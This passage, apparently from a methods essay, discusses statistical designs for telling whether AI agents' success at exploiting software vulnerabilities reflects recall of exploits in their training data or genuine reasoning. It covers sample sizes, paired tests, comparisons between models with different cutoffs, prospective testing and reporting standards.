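Roberts and colleagues used much the same design for programming problems, with a problem's popularity on GitHub in place of a public exploit. They used regression to estimate the effect of popularity separately for problems released before and after the training cutoff. For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the 95% intervals for the two effects don't overlap, but getting intervals that narrow took 6,738 older problems and 1,378 newer ones.

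*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) applied the same logic to programming languages. In Java, GPT-4o's success rate was 52.0% before the cutoff and 32.8% after it. In Scala, the rate dropped by 14.2 percentage points, to 21.6%, but it stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which have little public code to learn from. This pattern fits recall, but the evidence is weaker because the OCaml and Haskell scores were already too low to fall much.

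### What the estimate assumes

The estimate measures recall only if bugs with public exploits are easier than other bugs by the same amount in both periods. Newer bugs can be harder than older ones, as long as the increase is the same for both groups.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, made a similar assumption when they measured how much training on a passage helps a model predict it. They measured the model's improvement on passages it had just trained on, then subtracted its improvement over the same period on passages it never saw. This works if both sets would have improved equally had the model not trained on the first, which is a weaker requirement than the two sets being alike. They also assumed that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. In an exploit study, a wrong training cutoff date breaks this assumption, because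 the model may have read exploits that the tester counts as new.

Lesci and colleagues could follow the same passages through training, but an exploit study compares different bugs from different years, so its main assumption is harder to defend.

Older and newer bugs may not be comparable, because public exploits can take months to appear. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. Half of the exploits came out within two days, but the average delay was 91 days. A bug from last month may lack a public exploit only because nobody has finished one yet, while people have had years to write exploits for the older bugs. The tester can make the groups more comparable by counting only exploits that came out within, say, 30 days of disclosure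 in both periods, and setting aside bugs whose exploits took longer.

Difficulty may also affect success more in one period than in the other. In the GPT-4 results on Codeforces, each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the odds of passing a test case by about 0.08 for problems from before the cutoff and about 0.20 for problems from after it. If the same happened with exploits, lower difficulty would raise success more on older bugs than on newer ones, and the formula would count the extra gain as recall.

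The choice of scale can cause a similar error. Suppose an agent recalls no exploits, and its odds of success are 2.8 times as high on bugs with public exploits as on bugs without them in both periods. If its success rate on bugs without exploits falls from 35% to 15% because the newer bugs are harder, its rate on bugs with exploits falls from 60% to 33%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 18, so the formula wrongly attributes 7 points to recall. An analysis of odds would correctly find no recall, but it would be wrong if the gap stayed constant in percentage points instead. The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

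Familiarity with older code is less of a problem here than in a plain cutoff comparison. *CVE-Factory* describes GPT-5.1-Codex starting its edits by step 6 on a CVE from before the model's release, but exploring for 34 steps on a later one and then running out of time. If the model knows all the older code better, both of the older success rates rise and the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if popular programs attract more exploits and the model also knows those programs best.

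Researchers can check the estimate by repeating the calculation with an older but still capable model whose training cutoff precedes every bug in the study. That model can't have read any of the exploits, so the estimate for it should be close to zero. If it is also 8 points, the newer model's 8 points probably reflect the choice of bugs.

The tester can also use only bugs from close to the cutoff, so that those from before and after it differ less in other ways. *SoK* (2024), a review of methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, tried this with scientific papers. A simple program that looked only at the words in each paper scored 0.534 at telling papers from just before the cutoff from later ones, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that models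 are most likely to memorise texts published long before the cutoff, because people have had time to copy them. A study that uses only the last few months could therefore miss most of the recall.

### How many bugs it takes

The variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances of the four success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of δ, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [B₁(1 − B₁) + B₀(1 − B₀) + A₁(1 − A₁) + A₀(1 − A₀)] / δ²

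With the invented rates, the part in square brackets is 0.939. Detecting an effect of 8 points would then take 7.85 × 0.939 / 0.0064, or about 1,150 bugs per group. The total would be 4,600, three times as many as in CyberGym. With 100 bugs per group, the 95% interval for that effect would run from −11 to +27 points. Detecting an effect of 25 points would take only about 120 bugs per group.

So many cases are needed because each of the four rates adds its own uncertainty. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that a difference between two differences has twice the standard error of a simple comparison on the same data, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many cases. If the effect is also half as large, it takes 16 times as many.

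Computing costs are manageable for crash tests. Pu and colleagues spent about $4 per attempt on average, so testing 4,600 bugs once with and once without descriptions would cost roughly $37,000. The same study with full exploits would cost about $2.3 million, assuming the roughly $250 per attempt that Xiao and colleagues spent ($15,700 for three attempts at each of 21 Windows bugs).

Testing more bugs narrows the interval but doesn't fix a bad comparison. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts from before and after its cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The paper does not treat 8.5 points as an upper limit on contamination, because the two periods differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty. The same caution applies to any interval from the crossed design.

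### Getting more from each bug

Running an agent twice on the same bug, with and without the description, removes much of the variation in difficulty. In McNemar's test, if b bugs succeed only with the description and c only without it, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' messages, b was 23 and c was 6 for the stronger model, which gives z = 3.2. The 17-point drop has a standard error of 5.1 points if the analyst pairs the runs and 7.0 points if the analyst treats them as separate samples, so a study without pairing would need almost twice as many bugs for the same precision. By comparison, the difference between Pu and colleagues' two runs with an identical setup has a p-value of 0.48.

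Pairing helps show how much the 8-point estimate changes when the description is missing. It doesn't make the estimate itself more precise, because each bug is either old or new and either has a public exploit or doesn't.

Repeating each question divides the variance due to chance by the number of attempts, but doesn't reduce the variance due to differences between questions (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). In the kernel study, a little over a third of the variance came from chance. If that held in all four groups, five attempts per bug would lower the requirement from 1,150 bugs per group to about 820, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at about 730. Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each of 18 Firefox bugs, and it produced a PoC every time on seven of them. They would have learned nearly as much about those seven from a handful of runs.

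The analyst should average the attempts on each bug rather than count them as separate bugs, and should do the same for related tasks, such as several exploit primitives built from one CVE. Miller found that ignoring such groupings made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. The mistake seems widespread. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

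### Using models with different cutoffs

A study can save the most resources by running two models on the same bugs. The tester chooses bugs disclosed between the two models' training cutoffs, so that only the newer model can have read about them, and sorts them by whether an exploit was published before the newer model's cutoff. The tester then estimates recall by taking the newer model's lead over the older one on bugs with such an exploit and subtracting its lead on bugs without one.

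This version needs only two groups, and each bug serves as its own control for difficulty. If the two models disagreed on 29% of the bugs, as the paired runs in the kernel study did, detecting an 8-point effect would take about 640 bugs per group, or 1,280 in total. Models of very different skill would disagree more often, which would require more bugs. This version assumes instead that the newer model's lead from skill alone is equally large for both groups.

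There may be enough bugs for this. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), stated cutoffs run from June 2024 for GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, which leaves two years of bugs. Householder and colleagues counted about 44 CVEs with public exploits per month, which would come to more than 1,000 over two years. Someone would still have to turn them into tests. *CVE-Factory* does this automatically and succeeds for 66% of CVEs, but its tasks are about fixing flaws, so each would also need a way to check exploits. GPT-4.1 may also be too weak to be a useful control, and using a later model would leave fewer months of bugs.

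With more than two models, a regression can combine all the results:

log odds of success = bug effect + model effect + β × exposed

"Exposed" is 1 if the exploit was published before the model's cutoff and 0 otherwise. The bug effect accounts for how hard a bug is for every model, the model effect accounts for general skill, and β measures the remaining effect of exposure, which is attributed to recall. Only bugs that some models were exposed to and others weren't can provide evidence about β, and even these provide none if every model solves them.

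Expert ratings may not reflect how hard a bug is for agents, so estimating difficulty from the results has an advantage over adjusting for those ratings. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 13 of those 14, but for only five of the other seven. The regression still can't separate recall from skill if newer models have improved most on the kinds of bugs that attract exploits. The tester can partly allow for this by including a separate effect for each model on each type of bug.

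### Bugs whose exploits came out after the cutoff

Some vulnerabilities were disclosed before the model's training cutoff, but their exploits were published after it. The model may have read the CVE entry, the patch and discussions of the bug, but not the exploit. Comparing these bugs with ones whose exploits were published before the cutoff isolates the effect of exploit text in the training data better than any other comparison of existing bugs. This is because the model could have read about the bugs in both groups, and every bug in both has a working exploit.

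Such cases are uncommon because most exploits appear quickly. At 44 exploits a month and an average delay of three months, about 130 CVEs across all kinds of software should be in this position on any given date. A single benchmark would contain only a few of them, but a study of several models could use a new set for each cutoff.

A late exploit may also mean that the bug was hard to exploit, so the tester should compare bugs with similar delays. For example, a bug whose exploit took six months to appear and came out after the cutoff should be compared with one whose exploit also took six months but came out before it. Google's kernelCTF programme offers an even better match, because researchers submit finished exploits and a grace period then delays publication. That part of the delay has little to do with how hard the bug was to exploit.

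### Testing on bugs as they appear

The alternative is to measure reasoning alone, through prospective testing. The tester commits to a model, an agent and a rule for choosing bugs, then includes every vulnerability that meets the rule over the following months. Epoch's patch-gap study worked similarly. A model that doesn't change and has no internet access can't learn about an exploit published later, so the tests can run even after publication. But if a company hosts the model and can update it, the tester has to run it on each bug promptly or make sure the version hasn't changed.

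Fixing the rule in advance also stops the tester from choosing bugs that happen to suit the agent.

The main drawback is the wait for enough new bugs. The Windows test used 21 bugs from a two-month period, and its 38% success rate has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Halving that margin would require 84 bugs, four times as many, which would take eight months to collect at the same pace. By then the model would probably have a successor. The tester also has to build each target while the bug is new and keep working exploits secret until most users have the patch.

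Once some of the collected bugs have public exploits and a newer model has trained on those exploits, the tester can run the old and new models on the whole set and estimate recall from how much better the newer one does. This only works if the old model is still available, which is easiest to guarantee when anyone can download it.

### What a study should report

A study can't reconstruct some of this information afterwards, so the tester should record it from the start.

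- **Dates for each bug.** These include the patch, the disclosure, the first public PoC and the first public exploit, along with where the tester searched for them.
- **The cutoff used for each model, and its source.** *Harness or Model?* (2026) fixed its list of cutoffs before any scored run and added 30 days to the latest one. It also found that asking a model is unreliable, since DeepSeek gave three different dates. Later training counts too. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has pre-training data up to September 2025 but post-training data up to May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*.
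- **What the agent received and what counted as success.** A crash and a full exploit need separate results.
- **The result of every attempt on every bug.** Totals for the eight combinations are the minimum, but other researchers need the individual results to pair runs or try a different cutoff date.
- **The estimate with its interval, and the smallest effect the study could have detected.** *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can calculate the number of cases needed when two models tend to find the same ones difficult.
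- **Every comparison the tester made.** With enough subgroups, one will look significant by chance. The same library adjusts for the number of comparisons.
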